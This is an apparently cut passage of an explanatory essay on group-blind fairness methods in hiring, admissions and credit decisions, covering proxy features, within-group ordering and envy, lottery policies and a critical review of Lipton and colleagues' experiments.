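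An employer who deletes hair length from the data but still insists on exact parity is in this position. Removing the irrelevant proxy would mean that 20 qualified members of B lose places instead of two. Those 20 would lose out by chance, rather than because they look untypical of their group. Someone who objects mainly to being judged by hair length could prefer this lottery, even though more qualified people lose places. Without the parity requirement, the employer would accept the 0.6 scorers and ignore hair, so the problem would not arise.

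A looser requirement reduces the harm in every row. With an 80% match, permitting a gap of ten points halves the number of changes needed, and one qualified member of B loses a place instead of two. The ranking of the rows stays the same if the employer fixes the accuracy it will give up instead of the gap it wants. Suppose it will give up at most 4 expected correct decisions. With a perfect match, this closes the whole 20-point gap and harms nobody in B. With an 80% match, it closes 14 points and 1.4 qualified members of B lose their places. With a 60% match, it closes about 8 points and 3.1 lose their places.

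The classifiers of Ceccon and colleagues, which score 0.69 for race in criminal records and 0.93 for sex in US census records, give a rough idea of where real data might fall. On their scale, 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Hair length alone would score 0.8 at an 80% match, counting ties as half, so the two real scores would lie on either side of that row. The comparison is loose, because the harm also depends on how the predicted outcomes are distributed and on whether the clues to group membership are most informative near the cutoff.

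These figures describe the best possible group-blind rule. A DLP trained on real data cannot do better on average at the same parity and cutoff, and it may do worse if its model is too simple to represent the rule. A linear model, for instance, gives each feature one fixed weight, but the strength of a feature's signal can depend on the person's other features. In the example, short hair gives a signal of 1.43 among people who score 0.6 and 0.91 among those who score 0.4.

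### Several attributes, several outcomes and limited data

Employers often have to consider sex and race together. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, form a group for each combination of attributes, so two sexes and three ethnic categories make six groups. Checking each attribute separately would not be enough, because a firm could have equal acceptance rates by sex and by race even if it accepted all the white women and black men but none of the white men or black women.

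The cutoff in the two-group rule moves with a single group signal, but with more groups it moves with a weighted sum of the probabilities that the applicant belongs to each one. Yang and colleagues show that this holds for limits on both the differences between acceptance rates and their ratios. They compare each group's rate with that of the whole population, so their ratio differs slightly from the one in the p-% rule. An applicant's features may suggest membership of several groups at once, and the rule adds up the adjustments for all of them. The decision can therefore depend on a proxy for a combination, such as membership of a club popular with black women, even if that membership is only weakly related to sex or race taken separately.

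Some decisions have more than two outcomes. A firm might turn an applicant down, offer a junior post or offer a senior one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the best group-blind rule for such cases. For each outcome i, it computes

βᵢ(x) = ηᵢ(x) + Σₐ λᵢₐ(1 − P(a | x)/s_a),

and then chooses the outcome with the largest value. Here ηᵢ(x) is the probability that i is the correct outcome, a runs over the groups, s_a is each group's share of the population, and λᵢₐ is a weight that the parity requirement determines. The bracket is zero if the features leave the probability of group a at its population share. With two outcomes and two groups, it becomes a multiple of Δ(x), and the formula reduces to the rule with one cutoff and one price. With more outcomes, the same irrelevant feature can help an applicant towards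 a junior post and count against the same applicant for a senior one, because each outcome has its own weights.

When several outcomes tie for the largest value, their theorem allows a lottery among them. Because this exact rule is hard to learn from data, Zhang and colleagues also study a smoothed version that gives every outcome some chance, and a higher chance to those with larger βᵢ(x). Smoothing makes the calculation easier, but two applicants with identical features can then receive different decisions even when neither is close to a cutoff.

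All these formulas assume that the employer knows the true probabilities. In practice it has to estimate both η(x) and the group signal from past applicants, and Hou and Zhang work out how much worse the rule becomes as a result. Their method takes any estimates of the two quantities and looks for the smallest shift in the cutoff that brings the measured gap below the permitted limit minus a safety margin. The true gap then stays within the limit with a probability that the user chooses in advance, whatever population the applicants come from.

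The margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Even so, with the constants in Hou and Zhang's formula, guaranteeing demographic parity to within five percentage points at 95% confidence would take more than 200 million people in each group. They say they did not try to find the tightest margin, so a practical method would probably need far fewer.

Hiding the attribute makes estimation harder. A group-aware employer knows which way to adjust each applicant's cutoff, but a group-blind one can get the direction wrong for people whose signal is close to zero. Hou and Zhang's method therefore needs the permitted gap to be large enough to cover both these mistakes and sampling error. They also prove, for equality of opportunity, that if the permitted gap is too small for the available data, every method that guarantees staying within it loses a fixed amount of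 accuracy in some populations.

The other difficulty is that the rule multiplies any error in the estimated group signal by κ. In the hair-length example, κ is 0.05 when hair matches the group perfectly and 0.13 when it matches for 60% of people, so the same error would move an applicant's cutoff more than twice as far in the second case. Hou and Zhang's upper bound on the loss of accuracy also multiplies the error in the group signal by the size of the correction. Weak proxies therefore make the best rule less accurate and harder to estimate.

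## Must some better-qualified group members lose to less qualified ones?

In the hair-length example, two members of B who scored 0.6 lost their places, while 12 members of B who scored 0.4 gained places. An institution with a fixed number of places can hardly avoid such exchanges under partial encoding if it hides the attribute and wants more parity than a single cutoff gives. Divol and Gaucher prove one result of this kind for predictions, such as salaries, and another for accept-or-reject decisions. In both results, "better qualified" means having a higher η(x), the probability or average outcome predicted without the attribute.

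### Why fair predictions cannot keep everyone in order

A prediction function f *preserves order* if, whenever two members of the same group differ in η(x), the one with the higher η(x) gets the higher prediction. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose that η(x) itself violates parity and that a person's features never determine their group with certainty. Then, by Proposition 1 of Divol and Gaucher, no group-blind f that satisfies parity preserves order.

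The proof is by contradiction and starts from an f that preserves order. Within group A, f and η rank people identically and without ties, so f(x) determines η(x). The same is true within group B. The rule for converting f(x) to η(x) must be the same in both groups, because every set of features occurs in both and has only one f(x) and one η(x). Parity means that f has the same distribution in A as in B. Applying the same rule to the same distribution gives η the same distribution in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that η violates parity.

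If the model may use the attribute, the two tables can differ and the conflict disappears. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the most accurate group-aware prediction under parity. Suppose a woman at the 70th percentile among women has a market salary of $40,000, and a man at the 70th percentile among men has a market salary of $50,000. If the groups are equally large, the rule predicts $45,000 for both. A woman with a higher market salary has a higher percentile among women, so she gets a higher prediction. The correction therefore never changes the order within a group.

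Proposition 1 is weaker than it looks because it counts ties as violations. Divol and Gaucher's verbal description of order preservation allows ties, but their formula and proof do not. A firm that predicts the same salary for everybody satisfies parity and ranks nobody below a less qualified colleague, yet its predictions violate the formula. Some less trivial predictions also fail only because of ties. If 30% of each group have an η(x) above 0.7 and the groups differ elsewhere, the firm can satisfy parity by predicting one salary for people above 0.7 and a lower one for everyone else. This also ranks nobody below a less qualified colleague.

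Proposition 1 alone therefore doesn't imply that anyone must be overtaken, but a slightly stronger assumption does. Suppose that for every cutoff on η(x), a larger share of A than of B lies above it, and that no two people have the same η(x). A group-blind prediction that never reverses the order of two people can never fall as η(x) rises. If it rises anywhere, a larger share of A than of B gets the higher predictions, so parity fails. To achieve parity, the firm must either predict the same for everyone or rank some people below less qualified members of their own group.

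### Envy within a group

For decisions to accept or reject, Divol and Gaucher use a weaker condition that ties cannot violate. A rule is *envy-free* within groups if no group contains both someone it rejects but the single cutoff would accept and someone it accepts but the single cutoff would reject. Proposition 3, which again assumes that features never fully determine group membership, shows that the most accurate group-blind rule under parity is not envy-free unless it only adds acceptances to those of the single cutoff or only removes some.

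If the rule rejects some features that used to secure a place and accepts others that did not, it affects both groups, because each includes people with the rejected features and people with the accepted ones. Both groups therefore contain people who lost a place and less qualified people who gained one.

This argument applies to any group-blind rule that moves people across the old cutoff in both directions, even if the rule is not the most accurate one, such as a DLP that has learned a poor approximation. The condition on the features is also stricter than necessary. In the US census records, the values "husband" and "wife" reveal the sex of many married people, but there is still envy among women if some women lose places and less qualified women gain them.

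The hair-length example shows how the exceptions arise. With c at 0.5, the employer rejected some 0.6 scorers and accepted some 0.4 scorers. Suppose instead that the employer has no fixed number of places and sets c at 0.55 because bad hires are costly. The 0.4 scorers are then too far below the cutoff to be worth accepting, and the employer's best way to reach parity is to reject half of the short-haired 0.6 scorers. This removes 28 people, on average 24 from A and four from B, and leaves each group with 36 places. The four members of B lose their places because they have short hair, but nobody with a lower score is accepted. With c at 0.45, the employer would instead keep every 0.6 scorer and accept half of the long-haired 0.4 scorers.

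Both exceptions require a gap in the scores. The best blind rule accepts an applicant when η(x) is at least c + κΔ(x), so if A has the higher acceptance rate, the rule rejects applicants just above c who resemble A and accepts applicants just below c who resemble B. It does both unless one of these two kinds of applicant doesn't exist. When scores are finely graded around the cutoff, both kinds normally exist.

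A fixed number of places rules out the exceptions. A college that must fill 250 places can't only add or only remove people, because it must accept someone new for each person it newly rejects. Any group-blind rule that doesn't admit the top 250 therefore creates envy in both groups, unless all the people newly accepted or rejected were tied at the old cutoff.

Even where an exception applies, a less qualified group member can still be accepted over a better-qualified one, because envy-freeness concerns only pairs on opposite sides of the old single cutoff. If c is 0.5 and κ is 0.1, someone with an η(x) of 0.65 and a group signal of 1.8 faces a cutoff of 0.68 and is rejected, while a member of the same group with an η(x) of 0.55 and no signal is accepted. The old cutoff would have accepted both, so this pair does not count as envy under the definition.

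The propositions also don't measure how many people lose out. A feature that identifies the group with 99.9% probability still leaves membership uncertain in the formal sense, although very few people may be affected.

### Two meanings of "more qualified"

In Lipton and colleagues' version of within-group ordering, the more qualified of two women is the one with the higher probability of success given her features and her sex. Divol and Gaucher instead rank the women by η(x), which leaves sex out. The two rankings agree if sex adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known, as in the hair-length example. If sex does add something, one ranking can be the reverse of the other.

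Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, show that a group-blind score can put people in the wrong order within their group even without a parity requirement. Their result holds for calibrated scores, meaning that among all the people who score 0.6, 60% are in fact qualified. A pool of 200 applicants with two kinds of work history illustrates it:

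| Work history | Men | Men's chance of success | Women | Women's chance of success | Group-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 0.7 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Y | 20 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

History X gets the higher score only because most people with it are men, and men in this pool succeed more often. Within each sex, people with history Y do better. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. A single cutoff of 0.5 accepts everyone with X and nobody with Y, so it selects the less promising members of both groups.

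Suppose the employer has 100 places and requires parity. Because it sees only these two histories, it must accept half the applicants with each. Ten women with history X lose their places and 40 with history Y gain places. This creates envy by Divol and Gaucher's definition, since Y has the lower η(x). By Lipton and colleagues' measure, the women who gain places are better qualified than those who lose them, and the same is true of the men. The average chance of success rises from 0.20 to 0.28 among the women accepted and from 0.70 to 0.72 among the men. The expected number of successes still falls from 60 to 50, because places have moved from men to women.

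So a reversal in η(x) is not always an injustice to the person overtaken. That depends on how much sex adds to the prediction, which an employer can check only with data on sex. Okati and colleagues propose using such data to merge neighbouring score levels until a higher level never means a lower chance of success within any group. In their simulated screening based on US census survey data, this often required only slightly coarser scores and slightly different shortlist sizes. In the table above, it would have to merge the only two levels, leaving the employer with no ranking.

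### When the test score is itself the proxy

Economists reached a similar conclusion earlier, while studying how American colleges might respond to limits on affirmative action. Ray and Sethi (2010), in *A Remark on Color‐Blind Affirmative Action*, consider a college that sees only each applicant's test score. If one group tends to score lower, the score also provides information about group membership, which the college can use.

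The college has a fixed number of places and wants the highest average score among the students it admits, subject to a minimum share from the disadvantaged group B. That share need not be as large as B's share of applicants, so full parity is a special case. A group-blind policy assigns each score θ a probability of admission. Ray and Sethi show that the best such policy admits an applicant when

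θ + m · P(B | θ) ≥ k,

where P(B | θ) is the probability that someone with that score belongs to B, and the constants m and k depend on the target and the number of places. This is the group-blind rule again, with the test score in place of η(x). Applicants receive a bonus for having a score that is common in B.

According to the theorem, this policy must reject some applicants while admitting others with lower scores. The argument has two steps. First, the policy needs no lottery. It could use one only if the two sides of the formula were equal over a whole range of scores, which would require the bonus to fall by exactly one point for every extra point of score. Ray and Sethi rule this out with a mild condition on the score distributions, so the policy admits either everyone with a given score or no one. Second, if the policy also never favoured a lower score over a higher one, it would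 have to be a single cutoff. But only one cutoff fills the places exactly, and it admits too few members of B.

In a numerical example, group B makes up 40% of applicants to a college. The college can admit a quarter of all applicants and wants 20% of those it admits to come from B. Scores are normally distributed in each group with a variance of 0.5, and the mean is 0 in B and 1.6 in the advantaged group, A. The best blind policy admits people who score between 0.07 and 0.30 or above 1.94, and rejects everyone else.

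The formula explains the strange shape. Here m is about 2.18 and k is about 1.98. Someone who scores 0.2 has an 82% chance of belonging to B, so the bonus is 1.79 and the total is 1.99, just above k. At a score of 1.0, the chance is only 26% and the bonus is 0.57. The bonus has fallen by more than the score has risen, so the total is 1.57, which is below k. A score of 2.0 is high enough with almost no bonus, while a score of −0.5 is too low even with a bonus of 2.13.

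With these distributions and a pool of 1,000 applicants, 400 of them from B, about 60 people get in through the low band, including about 50 from B. Only about one member of B gets in through the upper range. About 130 members of B score between 0.30 and 1.94 and are rejected, although they all outscore everyone in the low band. About 390 members of A are in the same position.

Ray and Sethi compare this policy with three others:

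| Policy | Who gets in | B's share of places | Mean score, all admitted | Mean score, B | Mean score, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | above 1.76 | 1% | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| Group-aware | B above 0.81, A above 1.90 | 20% | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.37 |
| Best group-blind | 0.07 to 0.30, or above 1.94 | 20% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Best blind policy that never favours a lower score | above 2.13, or 14% chance from −0.92 to 2.13 | 20% | 1.75 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

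Reaching the target with group-specific thresholds lowers the mean score by 0.13. Reaching it without the attribute lowers the mean score by 0.39, three times as much. The ratio depends on the distributions chosen. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (Zitzewitz, 2025) estimates that at the University of California, Los Angeles, the loss from an indirect approach is four to five times the loss from directly moving places between groups.

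The blind policy also harms B by admitting its weaker members. It admits as many members of B as the group-aware policy does, but their mean score is 0.23 instead of 1.16. The gap in mean scores between the admitted members of A and B grows from 1.21 to 2.05. Colleges often defend affirmative action by arguing that a mixed student body breaks down stereotypes. Ray and Sethi point out that a college may reinforce those stereotypes if it selects the weaker students of one group and the strongest of the other.

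Applicants could also game the policy by answering some questions wrongly on purpose, since someone who expects to score 1.0 would do better with 0.2. Ray and Sethi suggest that a college could avoid this by recruiting from two separate pools, with a higher admission threshold at elite schools than at largely segregated schools, where scores are lower. If students can't easily move between the pools, and a higher score always helps within each, nobody gains by doing badly on purpose. However, a member of B at an elite school can still lose out to a lower-scoring member of B at a segregated school.

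### The lottery as a way out

In *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?*, Chan and Eyster (2003) had already studied the policy in the last row of the table. They knew that the best blind policy might favour lower scores, but considered only *monotone* policies, under which a higher score never reduces the chance of admission. Among these, the college can do no better than to admit everyone above an upper threshold, reject everyone below a lower one, and give everyone in between the same chance. This is equivalent to randomly drawing one of two cutoffs for each applicant. In the example, the cutoff is −0.92 with a probability of 14% and 2.13 otherwise.

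The lottery raises B's share because it gives less weight to the score, on which B is at a disadvantage. It also removes the incentive to do badly on purpose, and nobody has a worse chance than a lower-scoring member of their own group. Someone who wants better applicants to have at least as good a chance as worse ones, and accepts that some will lose the draw, could consider the conflict solved.

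After the draw, many better-qualified people have still lost to less qualified ones. In a pool of 1,000, about 825 enter the lottery. Someone who scores 2.0 and would have been accepted under the single cutoff now has an 86% chance of rejection, while someone in the same group who scores −0.9 may get in. By Divol and Gaucher's definition, these outcomes contain envy, as they must when the number of places is fixed. With the lottery, better-qualified people lose because of bad luck rather than because their score is typical of the other group.

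The lottery also lowers the mean score of admitted students by a further 0.12 compared with the best blind policy, to 1.75, and the mean falls within both groups. That is almost four times the loss under group-specific thresholds. The low band at least concentrates its admissions on scores where most applicants belong to B, while the lottery spreads them over nearly the whole range, and about 65 out of its 115 winners come from A.

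In the model of the 2000 working paper, *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?*, the college has no fixed target and weighs diversity against quality. Chan and Eyster find that a ban on using group identity always reduces diversity, because the college must now give up more quality for each gain in diversity. The ban may also reduce average quality, since the college may give up more quality in total even though it ends up with less diversity.

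A simpler lottery gives everyone above a minimum score the same chance and guarantees nobody a place. Grofman and Merrill, in *Anticipating Likely Consequences of Lottery-Based Affirmative Action*, analyse this as a compromise between separate standards for each group and selection purely by score. In Ray and Sethi's example, the minimum would have to be about 0.25 and the chance of admission about 34%. The overall mean score would drop to about 1.46, lower than under any policy in the table. But the admitted members of B would average about 0.73, well above their 0.23 under the best blind policy. That policy rejects every member of B who scores between 0.30 and 1.94, while the lottery would give them a chance of admission. Most of the loss would fall on the top scorers in A, two thirds of whom would be turned away.

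## What happened when such a method was run on hiring, admissions and credit data?

Lipton and colleagues ran Zafar and colleagues' DLP, a logistic regression that limits the covariance between the protected attribute and the score, on seven data sets. In simulated hiring data and real admissions records, it rejected some women whom an unconstrained model would have accepted. On five public data sets, one of them about credit, they compared its accuracy and acceptance rates with those of group-specific thresholds, but did not report who gained or lost within each group.

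The p-% figures use the ratio from the p-% rule, so 100 means exact parity and a figure above 100 means the disadvantaged group does better.

### Simulated hiring

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women, and used 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. Men have 11 years' experience on average and women have five, while women have longer hair. Past managers looked only at experience. An applicant's chance of being hired was

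1/(1 + e^(25.5 − 2.5 × years)),

which passes one half at 10.2 years. By these formulas, the managers hired about 54% of the men and 15% of the women. They treated men and women with the same experience alike, and hair length adds nothing to the prediction once experience is known.

The DLP slightly more than equalised the hiring rates, with a p-% figure of 105, by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years' experience, whom the managers would have hired. It also accepted several long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired otherwise.

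In the simulation, hair length runs from 0 to 35 and averages 17.5 for women and about 7.8 for men. For the covariance to be zero, women's average lead of 9.7 in hair length must offset men's average lead of six years in experience, so one unit of hair length must count as much as 0.62 years of experience. A woman with 12 years' experience and a hair length of 3 then scores below a woman with five years' experience and a hair length of 15.

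The paper gives no exact count of the women who lost out, only "several". About 25 of the 300 or so women in the test set would have had 12 years' experience, so several is a noticeable share of the best-qualified women.

Anyone who repeats the simulation has to correct the printed formulas first. They give the group coded z = 1 both the longer hair and the greater experience, although the text says that women have the first and men the second. Swapping the two groups in either line fixes this. Without the correction, the covariance constraint would put a negative weight on hair, and the less experienced group's long-haired members would lose out instead of its short-haired ones. (The formulas also give about one woman in six a negative number of years' experience, which looks odd but does not affect the argument.)

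### Admissions to a master's programme

The second experiment used 11 years of records on about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. The features include country of origin, fields of interest and scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test. The label is whether faculty reviewers rated the applicant above the bar.

Men and women had admission rates within 1% of each other, so Lipton and colleagues added bias to the data. They changed the label to rejected for 25% of the women whom the reviewers had rated above the bar. They then trained the models on half the records and tested them on the other half.

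They also trained a model to predict sex from the other features, and it did little better than chance. Its area under the curve (AUC), the measure Ceccon and colleagues used, was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Even these weak proxies caused unequal treatment within groups. In the test data, the DLP rejected 43 people whom the unconstrained model would have admitted. Of these, 38 were men and five were women, all of whom had features more typical of male applicants. Many of the people admitted only by the DLP were men with features more typical of female applicants.

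The unconstrained model had a p-% figure of 71.4. The DLP raised it to 77.6, and group-specific thresholds raised it to 78.3 at the same accuracy. This 0.7-point difference is weak evidence that one method beats the other, because it comes from a single test set with no error bars. Stronger evidence is that the thresholds could reach full parity, a figure of about 100, with less than one percentage point of further accuracy lost, whereas the DLP could not exceed 77.6 at any setting.

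That ceiling comes from the algorithm, because a group-blind rule can always reach parity if it gives up enough accuracy. In the hair-length example, an employer with no proxy reached parity by lottery. The DLP of Zafar and colleagues has only one setting to adjust, the limit on the covariance. Once the covariance is zero, the user cannot use that setting to bring the acceptance rates closer together, even if they still differ.

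Lipton and colleagues also added the bias in a way that favours thresholds. Random relabelling lowers every woman's recorded chance of admission by the same proportion, and a lower cutoff for women can correct that kind of bias.

Lipton and colleagues still had the reviewers' original labels but do not report accuracy against them. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates in those labels, so moving towards parity might have made the decisions match them better, even while matching the altered labels less well. The original labels would also show how many of the five rejected women the reviewers had rated above the admission threshold.

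The printed formula for the relabelling contains another slip. It multiplies each label by a random number that equals 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, which would keep a quarter of the women's admissions and delete the rest. To match the text, the probability should be 0.75, applied to women only. The baseline figure of 71.4 is close to the 75% that the text's version would leave in the labels, although a model that cannot see sex need not reproduce that ratio. Outsiders can't check, because some of the data are not public, as a referee of the paper by Lipton and colleagues noted.

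### Five public data sets

The third experiment repeated the comparison on public data with no added bias. Lipton and colleagues chose the strongest p-% figure they could get from the DLP, then looked for the p-% figure they could reach with thresholds at the same accuracy. The next table gives the p-% figures and, for the first two models, the accuracy.

| Data set | People | Protected attribute | Predicted outcome | Unconstrained: p-% (accuracy) | DLP: p-% (accuracy) | Thresholds: p-% |
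|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32,561 | sex | earns over $50,000 | 31 (0.85) | 29 (0.85) | 52.9 |
| Marketing | 45,211 | marital status | customer subscribes | 82 (0.89) | 102 (0.89) | 100.3 |
| Credit | 30,000 | sex | defaults on credit card | 88 (0.82) | 85 (0.74) | 100.0 |
| Employees | 1,470 | marital status | leaves the firm | 65 (0.87) | 69 (0.86) | 100.4 |
| Customers | 7,043 | marital status | leaves the company | 49 (0.80) | 84 (0.79) | 100.2 |

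Thresholds came closer to parity than the DLP on all five data sets. According to the text, thresholds gave a strictly larger p-% figure each time, but on Marketing the DLP's figure was larger because the DLP overshot parity.

The text also says that the DLP raised the p-% figure in most cases, and it names only Credit as an exception. But the figure also fell on Income, from 31 to 29. The DLP therefore moved results away from parity on two of the five data sets, the only two where the protected attribute is sex.

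The Credit result is worse than it looks in the table. Fewer than 23% of the people in the data defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be right at least 77% of the time and would treat men and women identically. The DLP was right only 74% of the time and still left a gap between them. Hiding gender can't explain this, because predicting the same outcome for everyone doesn't require knowing gender and would have been both more accurate and more equal. Lipton and colleagues attribute the result to the method's approximate optimisation, which doesn't guarantee accuracy.

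Accuracy is also an insensitive measure on some of these data sets. Only about 12% of the Marketing customers subscribed and about 16% of the employees left, so predicting the more common outcome for everyone would score about 0.88 and 0.84. The fitted models score 0.89 on the Marketing data and 0.86 or 0.87 on the employee data. When a model is hardly more accurate than one that predicts the same outcome for everyone, a large change in its decisions may reduce its accuracy very little.

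In three of the data sets, the predicted outcome is not a benefit. A person gains nothing from being flagged as likely to default, and whether an employee or customer gains from being flagged as likely to leave depends on what the company does next. On Credit, the unconstrained model flagged 10% of one sex and 12% of the other. If the columns list women first, as they do for the Income predictions, parity would mean flagging more women or fewer men as likely defaulters. Results on these data sets measure how well each method equalises two rates, but they are little evidence of who would be helped.

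The original table has some misleading headings too. For Income, it gives the protected group's share of the data as 66.9%, but the protected group is women, and *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) reports that these census records are 66.9% men and 33.1% women. "Protected" refers to the men, the higher earners, in the columns for recorded outcomes, but to the women in the columns for the models' predictions. A reader who took the headings literally could apply the lower threshold to the wrong group.

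The comparison may also have favoured thresholds. Their p-% figures on four of the data sets lie between 100.0 and 100.4, which suggests that Lipton and colleagues set the cutoffs on the test applicants themselves. The DLP had to satisfy its constraint on the training data and carry the result over to new people. An institution that decides on a whole batch of applicants at once could also set cutoffs on that batch, since this requires only the applicants' scores and group membership.

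### How much of the shortfall is the algorithm's fault?

The experiments tested only one DLP, and its covariance limit only loosely approximates equal acceptance rates. Some of its poor performance may therefore come from this approximation rather than from hiding the attribute. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) give the most detailed version of this objection in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*.

They point out that the covariance doesn't depend on the model's constant term. Adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change the difference between the group averages, but it can move many more people across the cutoff in one group than in the other. A model can therefore satisfy the constraint perfectly at one cutoff and have a large gap in acceptance rates at another.

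Another problem is that flexible models can bring the group averages together by changing a few people's scores a great deal, which barely alters the acceptance rates. When Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible models on 1,000 census records, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the gap in acceptance rates unless they also forced the model to be simple.

Their own method, SearchFair, adds a penalty for unfairness to the training loss and adjusts its weight by measuring the actual gap. It starts with one weight that puts the first group ahead and another that puts the second group ahead, then repeatedly halves the interval between them, keeping the half whose endpoints put different groups ahead. They prove that, under mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight in between gives exact parity. The finished model does not use the protected attribute,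 so SearchFair is also a DLP.

They compared the methods on several data sets, with the covariance limit set to zero. The table gives the gap in acceptance rates between men and women, in percentage points, followed by the error rate. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to use 38 descriptions, such as "black hair", to predict whether the person is smiling. Adult is the census data that Lipton and colleagues call Income.

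| Data and model | Unconstrained: gap (error) | Covariance limit: gap (error) | SearchFair: gap (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 25 (16%) | 21 (16%) | 2 (19%) |
| Dutch census, linear | 17 (19%) | 3 (23%) | 2 (23%) |
| Dutch census, flexible | 16 (19%) | 13 (20%) | 2 (23%) |
| Adult, linear | 25 (19%) | 0 (24%) | 0 (24%) |
| Adult, flexible | 21 (18%) | 20 (18%) | 1 (24%) |

The objection is clearly right on CelebA. The covariance limit nearly removed the difference in average scores but narrowed the 25-point gap in acceptance rates by only four points. SearchFair closed almost the whole gap without using sex as an input, but made three more errors per hundred people. A ceiling like the one in the admissions experiment could have the same cause.

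With a linear model on the Dutch census, the covariance limit did about as well as SearchFair. On Adult, every group-blind method that reached parity had an error rate of about 24%, the same as predicting a low income for everyone. A tighter constraint removes the remaining gap on Adult but does not restore the lost accuracy. Lipton and colleagues used logistic regression, which is linear, so the problem with flexible models does not explain their results.

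Nor does the looseness of the constraint fully explain their figure for Income, because other researchers made the covariance limit work on the same census source:

- In tests averaged over five random splits of the data, Zafar and colleagues found that the p-% figure rose as they tightened the limit, and that it reached 100 on the training data when the covariance was zero.
- Lohaus and colleagues closed the whole gap with a linear model, though only by giving up nearly all its predictive value.
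- *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports 100 runs in which 20% of the training records had the wrong sex. The covariance method was statistically level with a newer method on both measures of fairness.

The fall from 31 to 29 was therefore probably caused by something specific to the 2018 set-up, such as how Lipton and colleagues prepared the data or tuned the optimiser, so it is poor evidence against DLPs in general.

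The covariance limit also has a theoretical defence, even though the covariance measures the gap badly. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* studies the logistic regression of Zafar and colleagues with the covariance as a penalty instead of a fixed limit. It proves that, with unlimited data and a model free to take any form, minimising the loss gives the same decisions as the best group-blind rule for that size of penalty.

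The guarantee does not cover a linear model, which may be unable to represent the best rule. It also holds only up to a certain penalty size. Above that size, the training objective has no minimum, because the model can keep improving it indefinitely by making some scores more extreme. A penalty below that size may be too small to produce parity.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) comes closest to a recent rerun with near-exact constraints. They replace the yes-or-no decision in the p-% rule with a smooth curve that rises steeply from 0 to 1 at the cutoff. This curve stays close to the real decision for nearly everyone, so a limit on it is almost a limit on the acceptance rates themselves. With a steep enough curve, the p-% figure they got closely matched the one they set, both on the Adult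 data and on a set of law school records. They could also change the p-% figure with a covariance limit, but could not easily tell which limit would produce a given figure.

On Adult, Khatti and colleagues' network satisfied an 80-% rule with 81.4% accuracy. Lipton and colleagues' DLP was about 85% accurate, with a p-% figure of 29. The comparison is rough because the models are of different kinds, but it suggests that a well-built constraint can get far closer to parity on these data while losing about four points of accuracy. It doesn't show how well a DLP would do, because Khatti and colleagues define their network as taking the protected attribute as an input. They also don't count how many people changed places within each group. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2018 experiments with near-exact constraints, a strictly group-blind model and such a count.

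The main argument against DLPs would still apply with a better algorithm, because Theorem 4 of the 2018 paper holds however well someone trains the model. A tighter constraint could even harm more people. The DLP in the admissions experiment reached a p-% of only 77.6, so it changed relatively few decisions. With such weak clues to sex, it would have had to change many more to reach 100.

The hair-length example gives a rough idea of what that could mean. When hair matched the group for 60% of people, hair alone predicted the group with an AUC of 0.60, almost the same as in the admissions data. Exact parity then required the employer to reject 26 people it would otherwise have accepted. Eight of them, nearly a third, belonged to the disadvantaged group, compared with five out of 43 in the admissions experiment. The example's groups are equal in size, which may not be true of the applicants,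 so this is not a forecast. But it shows why a loose constraint can exaggerate the DLP's failure to reach parity and understate the harm of reaching it.

### How often better-qualified people lose out

Lipton and colleagues suggest that "the ease of producing such examples" should worry policymakers. The examples show that the harm can occur with an ordinary DLP and with features as ordinary as country of origin and field of interest. But the ease of constructing them doesn't show how often the harm occurs in practice.

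The five women among the 43 rejections are the only count of harmed people from real applications. If the 43 were a random sample, women's share of such rejections could plausibly be from 4% to 25%. The share of all women admitted by the unconstrained model who lost their places under the DLP would be more useful, but the paper does not report how many women that model admitted or what share of the applicants were women. Five is what random rejection would produce if women were 12% of the people near the cutoff, but if they were 40%, it would be far fewer than the roughly 17 expected.

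The bias in the admissions records was also artificial. With less bias, the gap to close would have been smaller, and the DLP would probably have changed fewer decisions.

The results reported for the public data sets can't fill this gap, because acceptance rates don't show which members of a group gained or lost acceptance. On the Customers data, the DLP raised the disadvantaged group's rate from 15% to 16%. It could have done this by newly accepting 1% of the group without rejecting anyone previously accepted, or by newly accepting 6% and rejecting 5%, a third of those previously accepted. The p-% figure would be the same in both cases.

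The tests by Zafar and colleagues have the same problem. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, where the protected attribute was age, their method narrowed the gap by rejecting more people from the group with the higher acceptance rate, without accepting more from the disadvantaged group. The disadvantaged group lost nothing if each of its members got the same decision as before. But Zafar and colleagues plotted only each group's total, and this group's total would also have stayed steady if some members had been accepted in place of others.

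## Do other fairness methods reorder people within groups, and is that always wrong?

Several other fairness methods change the order of people within a group, some of them drastically. Whether this is wrong depends mainly on the labels. Reordering does harm if the recorded outcomes rank the members of a group correctly, but the original order was already unfair if past decision-makers treated some members worse than others.

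### Three ways to measure it

A single reversal breaks within-group ordering, but as Baumann notes, a method can violate that ordering to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers therefore need a measure of how much reordering a method causes.

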